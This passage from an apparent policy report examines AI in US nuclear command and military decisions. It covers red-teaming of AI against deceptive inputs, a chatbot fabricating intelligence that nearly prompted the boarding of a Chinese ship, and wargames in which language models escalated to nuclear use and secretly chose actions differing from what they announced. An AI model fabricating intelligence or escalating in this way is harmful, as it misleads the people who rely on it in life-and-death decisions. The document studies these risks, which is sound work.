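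GAO has looked more closely at cybersecurity at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which makes nuclear weapons. It found that NNSA had little assurance that subcontractors were protecting sensitive information (GAO). HSToday's *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* reports that NNSA officials told the auditors that current weapons are so old that they contain little information technology at risk, but that weapons entering the stockpile after 2030 may contain more. These findings concern the weapons and their makers, not the command system, although modernisation is replacing old technology in both.

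The DoD Office of Inspector General has opened an audit of how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber risks in "high-risk" NC3 systems (*Project Announcement*, 2026). The audit's findings may never become public. The office's *Evaluation of DoD's Ability to Maintain Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (2025), which deals with command after a nuclear attack, is classified, with no redacted version available.

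### What Strategic Command measures

Strategic Command also tests whether launch orders would reach crews and whether the crews would carry them out. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, used freedom-of-information law to obtain the command's June 2020 instruction on these tests. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction in detail.

The instruction requires the armed forces to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid order and do everything necessary to commit a weapon within the time allowed. Where feasible, a test flight begins with a practice order, so that the test covers the whole sequence from message to launch. A radio link between an airborne command post and a missile site is rated satisfactory if it works 99 per cent of the time and unacceptable if it works less than 96 per cent of the time. The command redacted many other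 thresholds, including the number of tests it considers enough.

Strategic Command uses the figure for orders and crews to spot problems and trends, but leaves it out when estimating how likely a weapon is to reach its target. Hayes uses hypothetical numbers to show the effect of leaving it out. If a missile is 90 per cent reliable and its crew has an 85 per cent chance of receiving and acting on the order, the chance that both will work is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. This assumes that the two kinds of failure are unrelated.

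The instruction's measures would be of little use for assessing an AI-enabled attack. They do not cover performance during a cyberattack or the error rates of AI software. They are also based on the assumption that the order is genuine, so they cannot show how well the system would reject a forged one. Hayes proposes adding measures for several levels of cyberattack, for false alarms and missed detections by AI, and for how AI performs when someone feeds it misleading data. He acknowledges that Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020.

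General John Hyten, then the head of U.S. Strategic Command, told senators in 2019 that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months. He added that he could not effectively explain why, because the system had been built 50 years earlier through many different pathways. His record is impressive evidence that the system is reliable in peacetime, but it provides very little evidence of how well the system would resist a deliberate attack.

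Hayes worries that precise-looking figures could give a president false confidence that a nuclear war could be controlled, and so make nuclear use more likely. The claim that nuclear use would become more likely is speculative, since he offers no evidence that any president has relied on such figures. His doubt about the figures is better founded. It draws on Ashton Carter, a physicist and later defense secretary, who argued in 1987 that nobody could calculate a single meaningful probability that communications would survive a nuclear attack, because links would fail and recover from moment to moment and any estimate would depend on too many assumptions.

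### Red-teaming military AI

Most public work on red-teaming military AI concerns attacks on AI components. In 2019, DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception programme to develop defences against misleading inputs and tools for testing those defences. A later programme, SABER, aims to build a red team to assess AI in battlefield systems such as drones and ground vehicles under realistic conditions. Its results could help makers of autonomous weapons more directly than operators of NC3, although early-warning software that classifies objects could have weaknesses similar to those of battlefield AI.

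The test office, DOT&E, has been developing its own methods. In 2023 it was arranging a permanent test range for AI and planning to train red teams on models supplied by the Pentagon's AI office. In October 2024 it took part in an event at a naval research centre in Crane, Indiana, that paired attacking and defending systems that use AI. Only one of the 17 special projects it assessed in fiscal 2025 was listed under AI. The office was still working out how to test AI and was not yet doing so routinely.

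Commanders and suppliers also have to agree on who fixes a weakness. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said in April 2026 that the Pentagon must "write better contracts" for software and share risk with companies. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* explains that traditional contracts suit fixed hardware better than software that needs constant security updates. Each update could also make earlier tests outdated.

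Memorandum 11 is meant to standardize this work. The White House told agencies to draw up a plan for advanced computing by 3 September 2026, including an AI test range for national security if Congress provides the money. By 3 October, they were to submit standard methods for testing AI and a strategy that sets minimum security practices. Officials can classify the methods. Common methods would let agencies compare results and avoid repeating one another's work. But suppliers may learn to build models that pass the standard test without becoming much safer, so testers would also need to try attacks that no supplier expects.

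The memorandum also provides for partnerships with AI companies to protect their most advanced technology, including from rivals who copy a model by training another on its answers. These partnerships may include joint red-team exercises. The government might learn a good deal about AI from the exercises, but they do not test NC3.

A separate June 2026 memorandum covers the security of ordinary software in classified and military systems. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet*, it re-establishes a committee that can issue binding security directives to every owner of such a system, and it strengthens the National Security Agency's role in defending these systems. The fact sheet does not name NC3, but the systems it describes would include much of NC3. Binding directives could be especially useful for NC3 because many organisations own its equipment. But a deadline that suits an office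 network might force the operators of a warning system to install an update before testing it properly.

### AI attackers and NC3

No known public document shows testers using AI attackers against NC3 or a replica of it. They may have done so in secret.

The nearest evidence comes from separate passages in the test office's reports. The chapter for 2023 describes the virtual copy of older NC3 systems and, several pages later, plans for red-team tools that "may include AI-enablers", but it does not describe red teams using those tools on the copy. The report for 2025 lists assessments of NC3 and of AI as separate activities, and its account of the Crane event does not mention nuclear systems. Even taken together, these passages do not support an account of AI agents attacking a model of the nuclear command system.

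The question became more pressing in 2026 because AI companies' models had become good at hacking. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from public release that spring, citing cybersecurity risks, and The Record reported that the National Security Agency had gained access to it. In September, Anthropic published evidence that governments and other groups were trying to use advanced AI for cyber operations.

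A DARPA competition had already shown how fast the technology was improving. In the 2024 semifinal, the entrants' AI systems found 37 per cent of the flaws the organisers had planted in widely used kinds of software. In the final a year later, they found 86 per cent. The competition was meant to help defenders repair software, but attackers also have to find flaws before they can exploit them.

Until recently, a country's ability to search for such flaws depended largely on how many skilled people it could hire. This helped protect NC3, because few outsiders had the time or knowledge to study its old and unusual equipment. AI makes expert labour much cheaper, and modernisation is making the equipment less unusual.

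A model that can break into commercial software may not be able to break into NC3. An attacker can download a web browser and study it for months, but cannot easily obtain a military terminal or reach an isolated network. The attacker would also face encryption, guards and people who might notice something odd. A test on a good replica could help establish how much these barriers would slow an AI-assisted attacker.

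AI could also ease the shortage of human testers by handling routine searches while experienced people decide what to try next. A replica would be the right place to start, because an AI agent that exceeded its instructions on the live system could cause the kind of failure the testing is meant to prevent.

### What 300 clean trials can prove

Suppose a red team attacks a replica 300 times and the defence never fails. If the attacks were independent and each had a probability *p* of succeeding, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is about 4.9 per cent when *p* is 1 per cent. A defence that failed against more than 1 per cent of attacks would therefore get through all 300 less than one time in twenty. The testers can say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent.

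That may sound reassuring, but an attacker who uses AI can make a great many attempts. The last column below shows the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts would succeed if the true failure rate were as high as the trials allow:

| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate is probably below | Chance of a success in 1,000 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
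| 300 | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% |

The attacker's true success rate could be much lower, and real defenders might stop the attack after a few attempts. But 300 trials without a successful attack do not rule out that a persistent attacker would almost certainly succeed.

The calculation also depends heavily on the trials being independent. If the red team used ten methods 30 times each, and each method always gave the same result, it effectively carried out only ten trials. The failure rate could then be as high as 26 per cent. An AI tool that produces hundreds of slight variations on one idea could likewise make the testing look more thorough than it was.

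A larger problem is that the failure rate applies only to the mixture of attacks the team tried. Suppose only one of 1,000 possible methods works, and it works every time. A team that tries 300 different methods at random has a 70 per cent chance of missing it. The team's conclusion that fewer than 1 per cent of attacks succeed would be correct, since the true figure is 0.1 per cent, but an enemy who found the working method would succeed every time.

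More trials with the same 300 methods would not help. The team would need new methods, and no statistical formula can estimate the chance that an attack nobody has thought of would work. A successful test attack is therefore much more informative than a failed one. It proves that a weakness exists, at least in the replica, and gives engineers something to repair.

### Effects on human control

Test results can support keeping people in charge. Suppose a warning program accepts corrupted data in eight tests, and officers with access to independent sensors catch the error in seven. The Pentagon would have evidence that the officers improve safety and that they need those sensors to do so. If the officers caught none of the errors, they would add little protection. The sensible response would be to give them better information or more time, but an official who wanted faster warnings might use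 the same result to argue for removing the officers.

A good test result can be more dangerous to human control than a bad one. After 300 clean trials, an official might propose sending the program's warnings straight to the president's emergency conference, without waiting for an analyst. But if an analyst checked the warnings during the trials, the results apply only to the program and the analyst together, and the program alone remains untested. The trials also cannot rule out a failure rate just under 1 per cent, which would be far too high for software that examines thousands of harmless events a year.

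Overconfidence seems the greater risk at present. Hegseth's AI strategy treats parts of testing and certification as obstacles to speed, and commanders want AI to save minutes in a crisis. Outsiders cannot check the results, so few people could challenge an official who exaggerated what a test had shown. Testers could guard against this by writing down, before they begin, which decisions a good result could justify. Officials should not later cite a test of whether intruders can enter a network as a reason to automate the assessment of an attack.

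### The case for fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is an independent, periodic examination of a country's nuclear systems, meant to make accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use as unlikely as possible. It covers much more than hacking. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used its defence act for fiscal 2022 to order a review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons, NC3 and the system that integrates missile warnings. The Biden administration endorsed the review in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

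The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new generation of reviews that take AI into account. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that earlier safety procedures assumed that systems behave largely as designed and that testers can adequately validate them. Neither assumption is secure with advanced AI. The people who build the most capable models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models, so each group may miss dangers that the other would recognise.

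Williams shares Shanahan's worry that AI used outside the command system can affect nuclear decisions. This risk is the best reason to have a fail-safe review as well as the annual cyber assessment, because a team looking for intruders in NC3 would have no reason to examine an intelligence agency's software.

Each country would benefit from its own review even if its rivals did nothing, because the review would reduce the chance of the country's weapons being used by mistake. Unlike an arms-control agreement, a review therefore does not require inspectors or trust.

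There are reasonable objections to such a review. Carter thought people could suggest remedies for particular weaknesses but that the overall picture of the command system would remain "fuzzy", which is a reason to doubt any review that promises a final verdict. A review may also soon be out of date, since software changes faster than a commission can report on it. Few people have both the necessary security clearances and real independence from the organisations they would be judging.

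A complete list of weaknesses in nuclear command would be extremely valuable to a spy, so officials would have to restrict who could read it. Tighter restrictions would make it harder for Congress or the public to learn whether anyone had acted on the list. Military planners may also fear that reviewers will add so many safeguards against mistaken use that a genuine order could fail, which would weaken deterrence.

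These objections are stronger against a single large review than against smaller, repeated ones. Reviewers can notice that two supposedly independent warnings pass through the same software even if they have not calculated the overall chance of disaster. They could also check how each added safeguard affects genuine orders. The best time for a review is before a new AI program enters the warning process, when officials can still reject it without retraining staff and restoring the equipment it replaced.

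## What studies and incidents show about people and AI in decisions on force

Most safeguards on military AI depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias makes that less likely. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's good advice, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Training that makes operators more suspicious of machines could reduce automation bias but increase algorithm aversion.

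Language models raise a further problem because they can recommend actions as well as identify objects. Researchers have therefore begun to test what these models recommend in decisions on whether to use force.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports one of the largest experiments on automation bias, a survey of 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy.

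Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to answer and part of the aircraft was hidden. In most rounds, a supposed teammate then gave an opinion, and the participant could keep or change the first answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had received "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

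Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the estimated rate varied with how much they knew about AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject. If they are right, a short introductory course on AI could make soldiers more credulous about its advice.

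The evidence for the fall among participants who knew the most about AI is thin, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions correctly.

Changing an answer is also not necessarily a mistake, because someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a teammate. In practice, participants identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. The experiment therefore measured how willing people are to defer, which is only part of automation bias.

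### West Point cadets and wrong advice

A newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), distinguishes good deference to AI from bad. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main test used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against a printed guide.

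The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these trials and the civilians in 9 per cent, but those percentages also count trials in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and knowledge of AI, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

Even these rates understate how often people gave in, because some participants had already made the same mistake as the AI and had nothing to change. The practice scores allow a rough correction. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right and civilians 52 per cent. If they did as well in the test and half the advice was wrong, cadets abandoned a correct answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and civilians about one time in three.

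The study also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. That conclusion is doubtful because the researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it. A cadet who answered correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having rejected good advice. The number of trials supports this reading. If 236 cadets each played five easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of them, there would be about 519 trials. The study has 516, so it cannot have left out the many rounds in which cadet and AI agreed.

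The finding about wrong advice is more convincing, though the reason is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, had volunteered for a tiny amount of course credit, and took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots were familiar.

Cadets paid more attention than civilians to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two. In the experiment, the description had no bearing on whether the advice was right, although it is generally sensible to consider how well an adviser has been tested.

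Neither experiment could detect errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the software raised no alarm, as when a radar operator overlooks a real missile. The experiments also could not reproduce the effect of long experience with a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Random errors keep people alert, but a good military system might give an operator correct answers for a year before its first serious mistake. The experiments also lacked the stakes of real decisions on force, since no one died when a participant misidentified an aircraft.

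### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews identified targets with the Patriot, an air-defence system whose computer classifies objects on its radar and can either recommend firing or fire automatically. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three people.

The first was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars and would have directly threatened the battery. A friendly aircraft should identify itself by answering a coded radio signal, but this system failed. A British military inquiry found that the battery also lacked its communications links to the wider air-defence network, which might have given the Patriot crew better information. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and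 both airmen died. On 2 April, the Patriot system mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile, and Patriots shot it down, killing the pilot.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, which went uncaught because the established practice was to default to the automated settings. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a classification on a screen, a rule that allowed self-defence and no second source to consult, so it is too simple to blame the crews for trusting a computer. More suspicious operators might have hesitated, but the delay could have killed them if the object had been a missile.

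Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles, which made errors more likely to be fatal. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, later counted about 41,000 coalition flights during the campaign and only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged. Taking those nine missiles together with the two aircraft engaged by mistake, nearly one target in five was friendly, even though the two mistakes amounted to only about one per 20,000 coalition flights. The same arithmetic makes most alarms false in a nuclear warning system when real attacks are rare.

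Wrongly rejecting a computer's output can be just as deadly as wrongly trusting it. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and decided it was hostile. A rule telling operators always to trust their own judgement over the computer's would not have prevented the shootdown.

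### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report falsely claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim had come from an AI chatbot (Lillis and Cohen, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN, 18 September 2026).

An analyst in a special operations command had asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst did not catch the error, used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. The report came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, and it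 is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, according to *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026). A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff".

Commanders treated the report as accurate and began planning an interception. Military aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence, discovered how the analyst had produced it and called off the boarding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

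All of this comes from four people whom CNN did not name, and only two of them described the boarding team's preparations. The many other articles about the incident repeat CNN's account without independently confirming it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) quotes one of the four as calling the intelligence report "entirely false" and saying it "almost started a war". The second claim is a guess about how China would have reacted. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. No official confirmation or denial has become public since.

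If the account is right, human control failed twice before it worked. The analyst was fully in the loop, with access to the underlying intelligence and more than seconds to decide, but still passed on an invented conclusion. Other research on chatbots makes this less surprising. According to Defense One (2026), researchers at the Wharton business school found in January that people using language models came to rely on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

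The second failure was by the commanders, who apparently took the report's familiar format as a sign that somebody had checked the contents. That was usually true in the past, because an analyst had to spend some time and thought writing such a report. Once software can produce the format in seconds, readers can no longer judge from it how much care went into the report.

CNN's sources did not explain why officials made the last-minute check, so it is unclear whether it counts as a success. The safeguard worked, though uncomfortably late, if officers always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, but the military was lucky if one person just happened to be curious. There is some reason to suspect luck, because The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before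 and the armed forces have no joint standard for catching AI mistakes in selecting targets. Incidents like this also become known only when somebody finds the error. If the military had boarded the ship and found ordinary cargo, the navy might have blamed bad intelligence without checking whether a chatbot was involved.

Intelligence can also be wrong without AI. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. After weeks of dispute, inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. The 2026 case shows how an error can now pass through the system with people giving it very little thought. It does not show that analysts with chatbots make more errors than analysts without them, because no comparison of error rates is public.

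Observers can also blame AI for human failures. After an American missile strike killed more than 150 people at an Iranian elementary school in 2026, many critics suspected AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human error. Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have had reasons to defend the software.

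The Chinese ship was not boarded because preparing a boarding party takes hours, and somebody used that time to check again. Much of the military's interest in AI is in removing such delays and the people who work during them. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Many people in the larger cell were probably doing work that software does better, but some of them could have asked where a claim came from.

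In other cases, the problem may be the policy rather than the operator. Israel used a program called Lavender in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants, and according to early reports, people approved its suggestions within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong and that the controversy was really about how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept. If so, training operators to resist automation bias would have changed little, since they were applying the standard their commanders had set.

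### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers were testing language models as leaders of imaginary countries well before armies used the models widely. Two studies from 2024 attracted the most attention. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive and very sensitive to how the scenario was worded. Both studies tested models that are now several generations old, so their importance is mainly historical, as early work showing that escalation by language models was worth studying.

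In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games, for a total of 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and showed the change only to the side whose action it had replaced.

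At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games, all but one that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76 per cent of games, a model at least threatened a strategic nuclear strike, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action that the accident rule escalated to all-out war.

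Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself:

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, both by accident |

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose any of them. The furthest any model retreated was to the starting position. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents reduced their violence 25 per cent of the time after a nuclear move of any kind, and only 18 per cent of the time after tactical nuclear use.

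Deadlines had the most striking effect. In games without one, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four games against other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six of eight. Payne suspects that its usual restraint came from training in which people rate a model's answers, and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame it, but he cannot confirm this without access to OpenAI's training records. Whatever the cause, a tester who tried only the open-ended games would have judged the model far safer than it proved to be under time pressure.

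There are good reasons not to read the 95 per cent figure as a forecast. Payne's rules rewarded winning territory, so a model that kept the peace but lost ground lost the game. Some scenarios told the leader that "this opportunity may not come again", and one of the two leaders was given a reputation for taking risks. Payne (2026) points out in *Shall we play a game?* that the models were reminded how devastating nuclear war would be. But a reminder does little to offset a scoring system, and a model trained on novels and strategy books may treat the exercise as the fiction it was.

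The games also had no human players, so they cannot show that people would have behaved better under the same rules. Payne contrasts the models with the real leaders who have avoided using nuclear weapons since 1945, but those leaders risked losing real cities. A fairer comparison would put officers or students in the same game with the same points to win.

With only 21 games, the differences between models are also uncertain. Because the deadlines came with particular scenarios, Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario. He says nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results matter more for staff officers who ask a model to suggest options or predict an enemy's reply. If a model's reasoning never includes concessions, its list of options could omit them.

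### A benchmark for nuclear-policy advice

In December 2026, Scale AI and CSIS published a test closer to this advisory role. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) describes 151 expert-written scenarios on crisis escalation, arms control, and preventing or pursuing the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers collected about 380,000 responses from eight frontier models. In the crisis scenarios, the models' options ranged from doing nothing to using nuclear weapons. Some models recommended an escalatory nuclear option about 8 per cent of the time and others about 23 per cent.

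These rates look far lower than Payne's, but much of the gap could come from how each study counts. The benchmark counts single answers, whereas Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once. His games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 choices. If each choice had a 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in a game would be 1 − 0.9³¹, or about 96 per cent. Real turns are not independent, and the two studies may define a nuclear option differently. Still, a modest rate per answer can make at least one nuclear recommendation almost certain over a long crisis in which leaders keep asking for advice.

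The models were also inconsistent. When researchers asked each escalation question five times, the models gave the same answer every time for an average of only 43 per cent of questions, ranging from 25 per cent for the least consistent model to 72 per cent for the most consistent. A model that gave its most common answer 85 per cent of the time would produce five identical answers about 44 per cent of the time, so the average score could reflect a different answer in only about one run in seven. That would still be too unreliable for a human adviser on escalation, who would also remember his earlier advice. An officer who asks only once sees a single confident answer and has no sign that another run might give a different one.

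The choice of country made a large difference. Models recommended a nuclear option in 31 per cent of responses when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Adding sentences that pushed towards a nuclear strike had less effect. It changed the rate by at most about 8 percentage points, and the effect was not statistically significant for five of the eight models. This partly answers the concern that the models' recommendations depend entirely on the prompt's wording, although the country's name is part of that wording.

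The gap between countries may be reasonable, because North Korea's conventional forces are weaker and it might well be readier to use nuclear weapons. The models may also have learned a distorted picture of the country from news coverage. Scale AI acknowledges that the benchmark cannot distinguish these explanations. Which explanation is right would matter if intelligence staff used a model to predict North Korean behaviour, since an exaggerated forecast could make an ambiguous troop movement look like preparation for a nuclear strike. The Soviet VRYAN program similarly exaggerated the threat from American behaviour in 1983.

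Most of these questions have no answer key, so a low rate of nuclear recommendations does not show that a model gives good advice. If a model never recommended a nuclear option, its answers might reflect prudence, or a blanket rule that made it useless for studying deterrence. Multiple-choice questions can also leave out what a model would have proposed in a free-form answer. Scale AI recommends repeating each question and shuffling the order of the options. It also recommends reporting each policy area separately, because models that gave similar answers on escalation often differed on arms control. The company adds that even a well-run test would not show that a model is ready to inform national security decisions. The warning is to its credit, since it sells AI to the military and would benefit from more demand for testing.

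The benchmark's results go out of date as quickly as those of Payne's games, because companies replace their leading models every few months and an update can change how a model answers without changing its name. An army that relied on such results would have to repeat the test for each version it installed, with the instructions and data its staff would use.

Neither Payne's games nor the benchmark includes a person who receives the advice and decides what to do with it. The aircraft experiments do, but their task has a right answer and takes ten seconds. A trial closer to real staff work would give officers a model's assessment of a crisis, with the source material attached and a false claim planted in some assessments. Researchers could then count how many officers opened the source material and how many found the error, and test whether a deadline changed either number.

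## Arguments for and against letting machines decide to kill

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who studied autonomous weapons for the United Nations, separated two questions in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). The first is whether machines can select targets as lawfully as people do. The second is whether armies should let a weapon choose whom to kill, even if it can do so lawfully. Better engineering might answer the first question, but the second would remain open even with a complete record of human and machine errors.

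### Attacks too fast for people

The argument from speed is the oldest one for delegation:

1. Some attacks arrive faster than a person can assess them and respond.
2. A machine can respond in time.
3. Commanders may do what is necessary to protect the people under attack.
4. So they may let a machine decide when to fire.

The argument from speed is hard to fault for missile defence. A missile that appears 20 kilometres from a ship at 300 metres a second arrives in 67 seconds, and one flying three times as fast arrives in 22. The crew decide earlier, when they switch the ship's gun to automatic.

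But the conclusion does not settle what the machine may fire at. In a report for the UN Human Rights Council (2013), Heyns listed American systems that shoot down missiles, rockets and mortar shells, and guard robots that Samsung Techwin built for the demilitarized zone between North and South Korea. The robots detect people with infrared sensors. Human operators control them, but they also have an automatic mode. A person running towards a fence is much slower than a rocket, so an operator has time to look.

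Supporters can reply that people fire the rockets, and that killing the crew before they fire again would save lives. That is true, but a crew usually needs minutes to reload or move away, which gives an officer time to approve a strike. The philosopher Robert Sparrow predicted in *Killer Robots* (2007) that air combat would eventually become too fast for human decisions. He may be right, but a fight between two uncrewed aircraft need not kill anyone.

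### Lost radio links

Jamming gives armies a reason to want autonomy in attack as well as defence:

1. An enemy can cut the link between a weapon and its operator.
2. A weapon that must wait for the operator's approval is then useless.
3. Software that works without the link keeps the weapon useful.
4. So armies should let weapons choose their own targets.

If the link to the operator fails, software can still finish an attack on a target the operator has already chosen, as some drones in Ukraine do now. The weapon has to choose for itself only when targets move or appear after launch. These include mobile missile launchers and air-defence radars, which commanders badly want to destroy, so there is a real military need for weapons that can choose targets.

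Jamming also stops the operator from calling off the attack if a bus arrives or the enemy surrenders. The argument is therefore strongest at sea or in empty country, where little is likely to change for the worse, and weakest in a town.

### Machines that obey the law better than soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the main humanitarian argument for autonomous weapons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*:

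1. Soldiers often break the laws of war out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. Machines have no such emotions and need not protect themselves.
3. Engineers can build machines that identify targets and apply the law at least as well as soldiers do.
4. Such machines would kill fewer civilians, so armies should develop and use them.

His evidence about soldiers includes a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq. About 10 per cent reported mistreating civilians, by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily, and about 17 per cent agreed that all civilians should be treated as insurgents. 55 per cent of soldiers and 40 per cent of Marines agreed that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Most of these answers concern attitudes or lesser violence rather than unlawful killing, but they show that human conduct is not a very high standard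 to beat.

Heyns, who opposes full autonomy, gives an example of what a machine might do better. A frightened soldier who meets an unknown person may shoot at once, while a ground robot could move closer and fire only if the person fired first.

However, a remotely operated robot could also wait before firing, because its operator is in no danger. Much of the benefit Arkin describes comes from removing soldiers from the battlefield, and they could still decide when to fire from a distance. Arkin points out that abuses also happen with remotely piloted drones, but software could warn the operator or block a doubtful shot without having the power to fire. He also describes robots that watch for violations and report them, which they could do unarmed.

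The claim about engineering was a hope when Arkin wrote. He listed "daunting problems", including how to turn the law into rules a computer can use and how to distinguish fighters from civilians. Cameras and recognition software have improved greatly since, but for the claim to hold, machines using them would have to outperform soldiers who have the same equipment.

A machine that feels no anger also has no conscience, so it will carry out a criminal order as reliably as a lawful one unless its makers prevent it. A soldier may refuse to fire on prisoners. Arkin's argument is therefore much stronger for an army that wants to obey the law than for one that does not. It would give a law-abiding army a serious reason to let machines decide to kill in settings where tests had shown that this made civilians safer.

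### An opponent's autonomous weapons

Senior American officials have said that the United States may be "compelled" to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do, according to the Congressional Research Service. Their reasoning can be set out like this:

1. Rivals will probably build weapons that do not wait for human approval.
2. Those weapons will defeat weapons that do wait.
3. A government must not send its people to war with inferior weapons.
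4. So it must build autonomous weapons too.

Thomas Hammes, a former Marine officer, makes this argument on moral grounds. He finds it hard to imagine anything more unethical than sending citizens to war without the weapons to win, according to *A.I. Joe*, a report by Public Citizen, an American advocacy group that opposes such weapons.

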